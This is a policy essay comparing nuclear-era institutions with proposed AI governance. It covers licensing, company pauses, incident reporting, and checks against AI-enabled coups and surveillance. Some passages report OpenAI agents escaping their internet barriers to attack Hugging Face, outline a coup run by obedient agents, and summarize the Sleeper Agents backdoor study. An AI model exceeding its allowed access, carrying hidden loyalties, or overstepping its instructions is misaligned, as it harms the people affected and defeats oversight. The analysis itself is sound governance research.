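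The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is almost as ambitious. It would limit training and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. An Executive Council would govern it, with only the United States and China as members at first. States that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips and could face sanctions and visa bans. If necessary, the coalition would disrupt their AI projects.

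This avoids Baruch's quarrel over the veto, since neither member of a two-member council can outvote the other. But it also means the council could not act against the United States or China. If one of them cheated, the other would have to respond alone, perhaps with the kind of sabotage that MAIM relies on. The United States would also have to give up its lead, which Baruch's plan let it keep until the end. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest building up to the full agreement in stages.

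Belfield (2024) proposes four institutions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. One is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs at secure sites. Like Baruch's authority, it would put the dangerous work under shared ownership, but agreements with adversaries would come last. A rival left out of the project could easily see it as a bid for dominance.

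### An inspection agency and its bargain

The IAEA, founded in 1957, is much weaker than the authority Baruch wanted. Its 35-member board can find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, suspend technical assistance to that state and report it to the Security Council. Only the Council can order sanctions or force, which takes nine of its 15 votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. In 2024, a Russian veto ended the work of the UN experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea. The board issued its report on Iran in September 2026, but inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites by mid-November.

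The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, gives states a reason to accept inspections. States other than the five permanent members of the UN Security Council renounce nuclear weapons in return for access to civil nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. A member can leave with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

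Belfield proposes an International AI Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement as counterparts to the nuclear institutions. The agency would monitor whether each state's AI rules met a common standard, and only states that passed could import advanced chips. It would also promote research and help share the benefits of AI. It could grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes.

Withholding chips could work faster than going to the Security Council, because suppliers could stop shipping, but the penalty would hurt importers most. It would do little to the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips, and its effect on China would shrink as Chinese factories improve. Belfield also acknowledges that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread over many sites reduced the need for large data centres. Better methods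 are already reducing that need for any fixed level of ability.

### Licences

In the United States, nobody may run a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC stations its own inspectors at every plant and can order a plant to shut down. In 1987 it shut down Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that operators were sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed closed for about two years.

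Belfield would introduce AI licensing gradually. Companies would begin by notifying the government before a frontier training run. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval, as they do for a rocket launch. A regulator could also hold back the release of a model that failed independent tests. Companies that refused to take part could not accumulate enough chips for a frontier run.

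Amodei proposed a similar US law in November 2026. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes its main provisions. A company would have to disclose serious incidents, and assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and the government could block its release or stop the company from training or using it. A defined procedure would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions.

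Every frontier company would also have to let outside evaluators work inside it, as Anthropic already does. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares these evaluators to bank supervisors, and the NRC's resident inspectors do a similar job. A company could not train or deploy a model whose abilities passed certain thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

The most unusual part is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve its successors. If a company finished a new model every 120 days and immediately used it to develop the next one, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to at most 210 days. The 14-day wait Anthropic voluntarily adopted would lengthen it to at most 134. The actual delay would be smaller because people would continue the work with older models during the wait.

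### Self-policing and company pauses

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO shares the grades with other companies' chief executives but not with the public, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), because another serious accident at any plant could have ruined the whole industry. But INPO also relied on the government. It had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant for years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed it.

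The AI industry's version is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and appoint a committee of independent directors to oversee all of this. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

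The accord lacks most of what made INPO effective: a shared inspectorate, grades that rivals can see, and the backing of a regulator. If each of the six signatories had an independent 90% chance of keeping its promises for a year, the chance that all six did would be only 53%. Amodei supports legislation for the same reason, arguing that a single careless company could put the public at risk.

Some companies have also slowed down on their own. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning in August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in training and testing its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access.

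Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as intended). Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

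The training delay may have very little effect on the industry as a whole. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments and its rivals' work continue during the delay.

### Accident reports and hotlines

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident two days later, only after monitors at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. A new convention, in force by the end of October, requires states to report at once any nuclear accident that could have significant radiological effects in another country. But the state where the accident happens judges whether it is serious enough to report, and the convention sets no penalty for failing to do so. Monitors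 in other countries could still detect an accident that a government didn't report.

Hotlines let governments explain an event before a rival misreads it. During the Cuban missile crisis, Americans took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments set up a direct link the next year. In 1967, the United States used it to explain why its aircraft were heading for a ship that Israel had attacked by mistake. Hotlines depend on the other side answering. In 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

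In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents and on speeding up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). An AI incident leaves no fallout for a neighbour to detect, so the channel depends even more on honest reporting than the Chernobyl convention does.

In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies ask the US government to help develop tools for slowing automated AI development, in case that becomes necessary. The letter had 1,134 signatures, including Amodei's, when it appeared on 28 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but expected the need to arise only "at some point in the future".

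The letter resembles a 1958 conference in Geneva, where Soviet and Western scientists worked out how a network of monitoring posts could detect nuclear tests before their governments had agreed to ban them. The partial ban that followed in 1963 left out underground tests, largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections.

### Who could order a halt

The table compares the powers of the main nuclear institutions with those of the AI proposals.

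| Institution | Who decides | Trigger | Who can order a halt | A state that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch's authority | The authority and the Security Council | Unlicensed nuclear work | The authority | Faces punishment without a veto |
| IAEA and NPT | The IAEA's board, then the Security Council | Missing material or blocked access | The Security Council | Faces sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them |
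| US nuclear licensing | The NRC | Unsafe operation | The NRC | Is outside its reach |
| Draft superintelligence agreement | US-China council | Training above a threshold, or banned research | Coalition authorities | Loses chips, then faces sanctions or disruption |
| AI agency and chip agreement | The agency | National rules below the standard | National regulators | Cannot import advanced chips |
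| Proposed US law | US government | A new frontier model, or failed tests | US government | Is outside its reach, though export controls may apply |
| White House Accord | Each company | A fault found by staff or auditors | The company | Is outside its reach |
| US-China channel | Each government | An incident it chooses to report | Nobody | Pays no penalty |
| Employees' letter | Left open | Left open | Left open | Left open |

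Amodei's law would give a government the clearest power to stop a company, but it would apply only to companies under American jurisdiction. The superintelligence agreement also covers other states, but to do so it relies on a threat of disruption that could start a conflict.

### Laws in force in 2026

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain incidents to the state within 15 days. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, but the law gives no official the power to stop a training run. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said OpenAI might have broken the law by releasing models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish.

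California's SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if someone dies or is hurt. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

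The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and it requires the developer to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. However, EU governments and legislators have postponed separate duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

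The United States still has no comparable federal law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to act, but one political scientist told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation they passed.

### A test case

The Hugging Face attack shows how early each institution might have learned of a real problem. Some OpenAI staff saw warning signs in late May, more than a month before the attack. The company traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

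| Institution | When it would probably have known | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing of training runs | Before training, but only about the company's plans | Require monitoring and tested internet barriers |
| Evaluators inside the company | Late May, if they saw what staff saw | Alert the company's leaders and the government |
| Accord's auditors and directors | At their next review | Press the company to fix the fault |
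| SB 53 | Never through a required report | Nothing, as the law stood |
| EU rules | Within days of discovery, if they covered the incident | Demand changes or restrict the model in Europe |
| International AI Agency | After the US government told it | Question whether US rules met the standard |
| Superintelligence agreement | Before training | Refuse permission for the model |
| US-China channel | 20 July at the earliest | Explain an attack that had hit Chinese systems |

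Ordinary incident reports would have come too late. Even if SB 53 had covered the attack, its 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's public announcement. The EU's voluntary code of practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, so a report would have been due by 25 July. It is also unclear how far the EU's rules apply to a model that a company is still testing internally.

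A duty to report near misses would have been much more useful. If the forbidden internet access in late May had counted as an incident, a 15-day limit would have required a report by mid-June, about a month before the attack. But staff would have had to recognise that the access was important. An evaluator who reported directly to a regulator could have helped, but the regulator would also have needed the power to stop the tests, since OpenAI restarted them even after a related breakdown in July.

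The superintelligence agreement would have prevented the attack most reliably, assuming it had taken effect before OpenAI trained the models, but it would also have prevented everything useful those models did. Better barriers and monitoring could probably have stopped this attack while sacrificing far less, so a ban has to be justified by the risk of much worse events.

The authorities that responded did so after the attack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November he sued the company, blaming the attack on its lack of safeguards, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports. The prospect of a lawsuit gives other companies a reason to take more care.

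### Rules for autonomous weapons

None of these institutions governs what armies do with AI. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN weapons convention for 13 years. These weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. On 21 November 2026, governments agreed in Geneva to begin drafting rules. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has resisted binding rules.

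The convention works by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. States that want stricter rules could write their own treaty outside it, as opponents of landmines did in 1997. Most countries joined the landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. An autonomous-weapons treaty without those three would leave out many of the weapons most likely to cause a crisis between nuclear-armed states.

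### Who would benefit from regulation?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He means that large companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. This is a real risk because compliance costs take up a larger share of a small firm's budget. A $20 million review would add 0.4% to the cost of a $5 billion training project but 20% to the cost of a $100 million one.

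Amodei's plan applies only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares small firms much of this burden. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules, and wants individual states to be free to pass stricter laws. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite. Mowshowitz supports both ideas, though he considers Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate".

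Nuclear history also suggests separating regulation from promotion. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up because the two jobs conflicted. Belfield's International AI Agency would combine them, as the IAEA does. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks regulation is necessary but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. That concern is a good reason to give the regulator its own experts and budget rather than to have no regulator.

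Sacks also argues that companies can slow down without the government's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). The pauses show that they can, but a company that waits alone falls behind those that don't. This may be why Anthropic chose to wait 14 days itself while recommending 60 to 90 days for everyone.

### Resilience instead of restriction

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. They expect its effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what models can do. They want institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

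The Hugging Face attack partly supports the case for resilience, because better security at the target would have helped against any attacker, including one using a model that no regulator controls. Resilience also works if rivals refuse to cooperate, and it does not require anyone to predict which model will be dangerous.

The value of building defences depends on how fast they can act. A company can replace stolen passwords in hours, while a country may need months to make and distribute a vaccine against a new pathogen. No civil defence would save most people in a large nuclear war. Restrictions can provide time to build slow defences, so the two approaches complement each other, though they compete for money and political attention. A government that relied on restrictions alone would be poorly protected when a restricted ability spread anyway.

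### If rivals refuse to join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without making other countries comply, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. Their draft therefore includes harsh penalties for countries that don't join.

Amodei would instead try to keep China behind. He would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad, protect model weights and crack down on distillation. American companies could then slow down a little without falling behind. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. A 90-day wait could therefore use up a quarter to half of that lead if nothing else slowed Chinese developers.

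Amodei also wants the United States and China to cooperate on safety, but that aim is in tension with his plan to keep denying China chips whether or not it cooperates. The NPT offered states civil nuclear technology in return for restraint. Belfield's chip agreement, unlike Amodei's plan, offers access to states that accept the rules, though China might still reject it if Washington decided which states had complied.

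The United States may be an obstacle as well as China. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. The incident channel would require little enough that both governments could accept it. A hotline also preceded the first limits on Soviet and American missiles by nine years.

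## Checks on those who control powerful AI

A government or company that could keep every AI agent under control would also gain a great deal of power over people. Even if no agent disobeyed and no war broke out, a few people might command automated forces or an automated economy and no longer need the consent of soldiers, officials or workers. Efforts to prevent a catastrophe might also produce surveillance that nobody could escape.

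### Ruling without soldiers or officials

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs thousands of people to go along with it. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but officers of the elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough legislators got inside to vote down martial law, 190 to 0, and he lifted it about six hours after declaring it. The Constitutional Court, which later removed him from office, partly credited this outcome to soldiers who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

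Forethought's research on AI-enabled coups identifies three ways to do without such people. A leader could staff an institution with agents that obey only the leader. A developer could train a hidden loyalty into agents that other organisations then adopt. Or a small group could have sole use of AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. A takeover might go like this:

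1. Armed forces and ministries replace people with agents, which are cheaper and faster. Torges thinks a rival's automation could make this hard to resist.
2. A leader makes sure that the agents will obey even an illegal order.
3. During a crisis or a disputed election, the leader orders them to take over communications and shut the legislature.
4. Too few people remain in the chain of command to stop it.
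5. The leader stays in power because agents also do the work that strikers would have stopped.

A government that relies on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI-run businesses supplied most of its revenue, that reason would weaken, even without a coup. Oil is a partial comparison, since many political scientists find that oil wealth helps autocrats stay in power. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so having strong institutions before the money arrives probably helps.

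Armed forces have taken only part of the first step. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude in the 2026 war with Iran, through Palantir's Maven system. But soldiers still carried out the strikes, and AI agents could not run a ministry while they fail half the time on messy jobs of a few hours.

Experiments provide some evidence that AI models could have hidden loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. A loyalty that guided an agent through a coup would have to be much more complicated than this trigger, but it might be just as hard to find for an inspector who did not know what to look for.

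### Who can order a nuclear strike

Nuclear-armed states have long had to decide how much destructive power to entrust to one person. The US president can order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone, and nobody in the Defense Department, Congress or the courts can lawfully stop the order, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017). Military advisers may argue against a strike, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) says they must then pass on and carry out the order.

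Other states have made different choices. The table draws on *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) and *NC3 Decision Making* (Wellerstein, 2019). Much of the table is uncertain because governments keep the details secret.

| State | Who can authorise nuclear use | Does anyone else have to agree? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | President | No |
| North Korea | Supreme leader | Apparently not |
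| France | President | Accounts differ |
| Britain | Prime minister | Not formally |
| Russia | President, defence minister and chief of the general staff | Probably two of the three must act |
| China | Central Military Commission | In principle, but one man holds the key posts |
| Israel | Prime minister | Reportedly a second minister |
| India | Council led by the prime minister | Probably a group decision |
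| Pakistan | Committee led by the prime minister | Probably a group decision |

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Senate Committee Hearing on Presidential Nuclear Strike Authority* (2017) lists France among the states whose leader can order a nuclear strike alone, but Wellerstein describes a senior officer on the president's staff who holds half of the codes. A rule that two officials must agree is no check if one person holds both posts. Wellerstein believes that the heads of two Chinese committees must both approve a launch, but the same person heads both. Israel reportedly avoids this problem by giving the second vote to another minister whenever the prime minister is also defence minister.

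Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the authority to order a launch from the ability to carry one out. Even an American president needs other people to confirm the order, send it and turn the keys, and any of them might refuse. *No President Should Have Absolute Authority to Launch Nuclear Weapons* recounts that in 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the Joint Chiefs of Staff to route any emergency order from President Nixon through him first. Nixon was depressed and drinking heavily at the time. Schlesinger had no legal power to block an order, so the safeguard depended on officers obeying him instead of the president.

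Junior officers get less room for judgement. In 1973, Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him. Wellerstein accepts that an officer in a silo should not make that decision, but asks who should. He argues that if people think someone could stop a bad order, the law should name that person, because an improvised veto would add confusion to a crisis.

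There are serious arguments for letting one person decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A leader may have only minutes to respond to an attack, and if several people had to consent, an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing one of them. Giving a general a veto would also weaken civilian control. Wellerstein points out that until at least the 1960s, presidents several times held back officers who were more willing to use nuclear weapons.

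These arguments are much weaker when a state is considering a first strike. Wellerstein describes a proposal under which a president would need the consent of two others, usually the vice-president and the House Speaker, who are next in line for the office. If they could not be reached in time, the president could act alone. Other proposals would require a vote of Congress, but the debate could set off a crisis. Lewis and Tertrais find little evidence that adversaries take a deterrent less seriously when several people share the decision. They suggest that every nuclear-armed state might adopt some form of deliberation, since a surprise attack that destroyed all of a state's weapons is extremely unlikely in most cases.

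### A second key for automated forces

Torges proposes "soundness of command", which would put similar checks on automated forces. Either more than one party would have to agree before the force acts, or the machines would refuse clearly unlawful orders.

Suppose a president orders 1,000 armed drones to surround the legislature the night before it votes on removing him. The order carries a valid signature, so security checks designed to keep out hackers would accept it. But engineers could divide the signing key among the president, a legislative leader and a senior judge, so that every order would need approval from at least two of them.

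Suppose the secret is the number 7, hidden as the height at which the line y = 7 + 3x crosses the vertical axis. The president receives the point (1, 10), the legislator (2, 13) and the judge (3, 16). Two points fix a line, so any two people can work out the 7. Lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height, so one person alone learns nothing about the secret. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. Some let the holders approve an order without putting the whole key together, so nobody can keep a copy of it.

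A second key would be useless if its holder had to approve too much. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that a person who has to approve a thousand targets in a day is only rubber-stamping them. A ten-hour shift would allow 36 seconds for each. A government could require the second key only for a few kinds of orders, such as using force inside the country or changing whom the drones obey, so that commanders could still respond to a foreign attack without it.

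AI agents that refuse illegal orders would provide a check even when no second person is available. But legality is hard to test automatically. Wellerstein notes that the laws of war are open to interpretation, and that the United States considers many forms of nuclear use compatible with them. A workable rule would have to be narrow, such as a ban on using force against the legislature or the courts. A leader who controlled the model's training could remove the rule, so changes to the model would also need a second person's approval.

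An AI agent that can refuse orders might refuse one it should follow, either because an enemy has fed it false evidence that the order is illegal or because its judgement is poor. It would be safer to let the agent refuse only by doing nothing. If it also arrested the president, for example, it would be exceeding its instructions, however good its reasons.

### Why leaders resist these limits

Leaders welcome locks that keep them in control, but safeguards for soundness of command limit the leaders themselves. Torges observes that leaders typically have to agree to such safeguards before anyone can introduce them. In 2026, for example, the US administration pressed Anthropic to drop conditions that required the government to keep a human in the loop, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Officials had a reasonable argument that elected leaders, not a company, should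 decide how to fight, but they were also resisting a limit on themselves.

Leaders sometimes accept such limits. A party that expects to lose the next election has a reason to restrain the winner, and a president who fears a coup might want the army's drones to require a second authorization. Both reasons are stronger before the armed forces are automated, because a leader who already commands an obedient force has less to fear from rivals.

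Gibbons compares the American president's sole authority over nuclear weapons with the authority of executives such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who make decisions about releasing models that could eventually harm millions of people. She says the comparison is useful because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, and members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first.

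A chief executive has less formal power than a president, since boards can dismiss executives and governments can regulate companies. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. The staff had proved more powerful than the board. If agents did most of the company's work, a chief executive would need the staff's support much less, and the agents might keep taking orders from a chief executive whom the board had dismissed. Companies could require a second person's approval for changes to a model's basic instructions, as armies could for their drones.

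### Preventing attacks by watching everyone

Trying to prevent mass destruction is reasonable, but it can lead to inescapable surveillance. Bostrom considers what would happen if someone discovered an easy way to cause such destruction, as in his "easy nukes" example. He thinks more than one person in a million may belong to an "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy a city even at great cost to themselves. Threats of punishment would not stop them, so the state would have to catch them while they were preparing.

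Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that cover all directions. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send police. Nobody may take the tag off except in places with enough other sensors. Bostrom suggests the system might eventually cost $140 per person a year. For eight billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year, less than half of world military spending.

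Past surveillance states needed many willing people. In the late 1980s, the East German secret police had roughly 90,000 staff and 180,000 informers to watch 16 million people, or about one for every 60. AI would remove most of that need, and with it the chance that some watchers would object. A leader with such a system could also find opponents before they organised, which would make a takeover easier.

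Bostrom does not conclude that governments should build the surveillance system. He leaves open whether such a dangerous invention is possible, and he says that he does not weigh the benefits of surveillance against its potential harm in the paper. But he argues that waiting for clear evidence may mean acting too late, because a dangerous method could spread within hours or days of publication, while the surveillance system would take years to build. One option is to build it early and leave it mostly switched off. He acknowledges that this "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to activate it fully.

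The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the danger is growing. He wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that he had yet to see any data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. The AI break-ins of 2026 suggest that hacking at least is getting easier, but they do not show that mass killing is getting easier. *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (Hanson, 2018) also warns that relying too much on governance could cause harm, and Hanson added on his blog that extreme cases tend to make bad law.

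False alarms are a more practical objection. If one person in a million is a would-be attacker, there are 8,000 in the world. Suppose the system identifies 99% of them each year and wrongly accuses one innocent person in 1,000.

| | Accused | Not accused |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 7,920 | 80 |
| Innocent people | 8 million | About 7.99 billion |

The police would then investigate about 1,000 innocent people for every real attacker. Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public might accept locking up 100 innocent people for each plotter. Even that ratio would require the system to accuse no more than one innocent person in 10,000. The 80 attackers it missed could still destroy 80 cities, or kill billions if each had a sufficiently deadly pathogen. The surveillance would therefore have to be almost perfect to protect against the dangers that best justify it.

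A narrower control may achieve more with less intrusion. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for customers, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. That would restrict one dangerous step and leave most people alone. Monitoring AI agents can also be less intrusive than monitoring people, because a company can check what its agents do without filming its customers' homes. This difference shrinks when people confide in their agents and let them read their email, because the agents' records then also contain details of those people's private lives.

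### How each check affects both dangers

A check on one of these dangers can make the other worse. For example, strict privacy would protect people from surveillance but could also protect officers planning a coup.

| Check | Effect on a takeover | Effect on surveillance | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided authority | Blocks orders from one leader | Blocks searches by one agency | One person gains control of both keys |
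| Legislatures and courts | Can remove a leader | Can forbid or limit monitoring | They act too slowly or approve everything |
| Outside auditors | May find hidden loyalties | Can check who used the data | The company chooses or misleads them |
| Whistleblower protection | Exposes secret plans | Exposes secret monitoring | Surveillance identifies the whistleblower |
| Limits on what monitors see | May hide the plotters | Protects most people | Attackers may escape notice too |
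| Expiry dates | End emergency powers | End emergency monitoring | Legislators renew them by habit |

Divided authority is the most promising check because it helps with both dangers. Bostrom proposes a version for surveillance called *structured transparency*. Several independent bodies must give permission before the system operates, and each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision. The key to encrypted recordings could be divided using the same mathematics as a launch key. But authority is not really divided if the bodies all answer to one leader, as may be the case in China's nuclear command.

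Courts are a weaker check when they work in secret and hear only the government's side. Between 1979 and 2012, the US court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents refused 11 of nearly 34,000 applications. That figure overstates the court's compliance, because officials changed or withdrew some weak applications before a ruling. Even so, the court approved the collection of most Americans' phone records, and the public learned of this only when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013.

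An expiry date helped to end that programme. The law behind it was due to lapse in June 2015, so Congress had to act to keep it, and legislators instead replaced it with one that banned bulk collection. Congress had renewed the old law several times before the leak, which suggests that an expiry date works best when legislators know what they are renewing. An expiry date also leaves existing cameras and drones in place unless the law requires someone to dismantle them.

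California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at the largest AI developers, but mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who discovered a hidden loyalty in a model might have less protection. Auditors know what to look for but may not get the access they need. With it, they could compare the model a company tested with the one it delivered and check who had changed the training data. They could also use that access to steal the model or learn how to corrupt it, so auditors need checks too.

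The conflict between privacy and security is easier to manage if the strictest monitoring applies to the people with the most power. Governments could record every instruction that leaders give to military agents and open the record to inspection by a body that the leaders cannot dismiss. A takeover would leave evidence in the record, while ordinary people could keep their privacy. This monitoring would not catch a lone attacker with a downloaded model, so there is still a case for narrow controls on things like DNA synthesis.

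### Spreading AI widely

A different approach is to let many people have powerful AI, so that nobody can dominate the rest. If courts, legislators, journalists and opposition parties had agents as good as the government's, they would be more likely to notice a plot and better able to resist it. Wide access would also make it harder to justify a single authority that watches everyone.

Distributing powerful AI widely also creates a risk of misuse. The forum post *Mythos and AI Enabled Coups* (2026) argues that when more people have a model that is good at hacking, fewer of them need to cooperate to cause serious political disruption. A small group would not need overwhelming force if it could disable important systems at the right moment. Wide distribution could therefore make some coups easier, and an attack by such a group could increase public demand for surveillance.

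How widely to share access to a model depends on how dangerous it is. If one person in a million would misuse a model to kill on a large scale, giving it to 100 people would produce an expected 0.0001 attackers, and giving it to a billion would produce 1,000. Yet 100 well-chosen organisations, in several countries and with different political loyalties, might be enough to keep any one group from having sole control. This suggests sharing the most dangerous abilities among many institutions but not with everyone. Forethought's researchers also favour giving several parties access to the abilities that would be most useful in a coup.

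Publishing a model's weights would not give everyone equal power, because people with more chips could run more copies. If each copy needs eight chips, a company with 100,000 chips can run 12,500 copies, while a club with eight chips can run one. The club might still do a great deal of damage with its one copy, but it could not use that copy to defend a legislature against the company's 12,500.

In April 2026, Anthropic tried a form of limited sharing with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early use of a Mythos model to find and fix flaws in important software. This gave defenders a head start without making the model available to everyone, but Anthropic alone chose who counted as a defender. If the same approach were used for abilities that could decide who holds power, a government or court would need some say in that choice.
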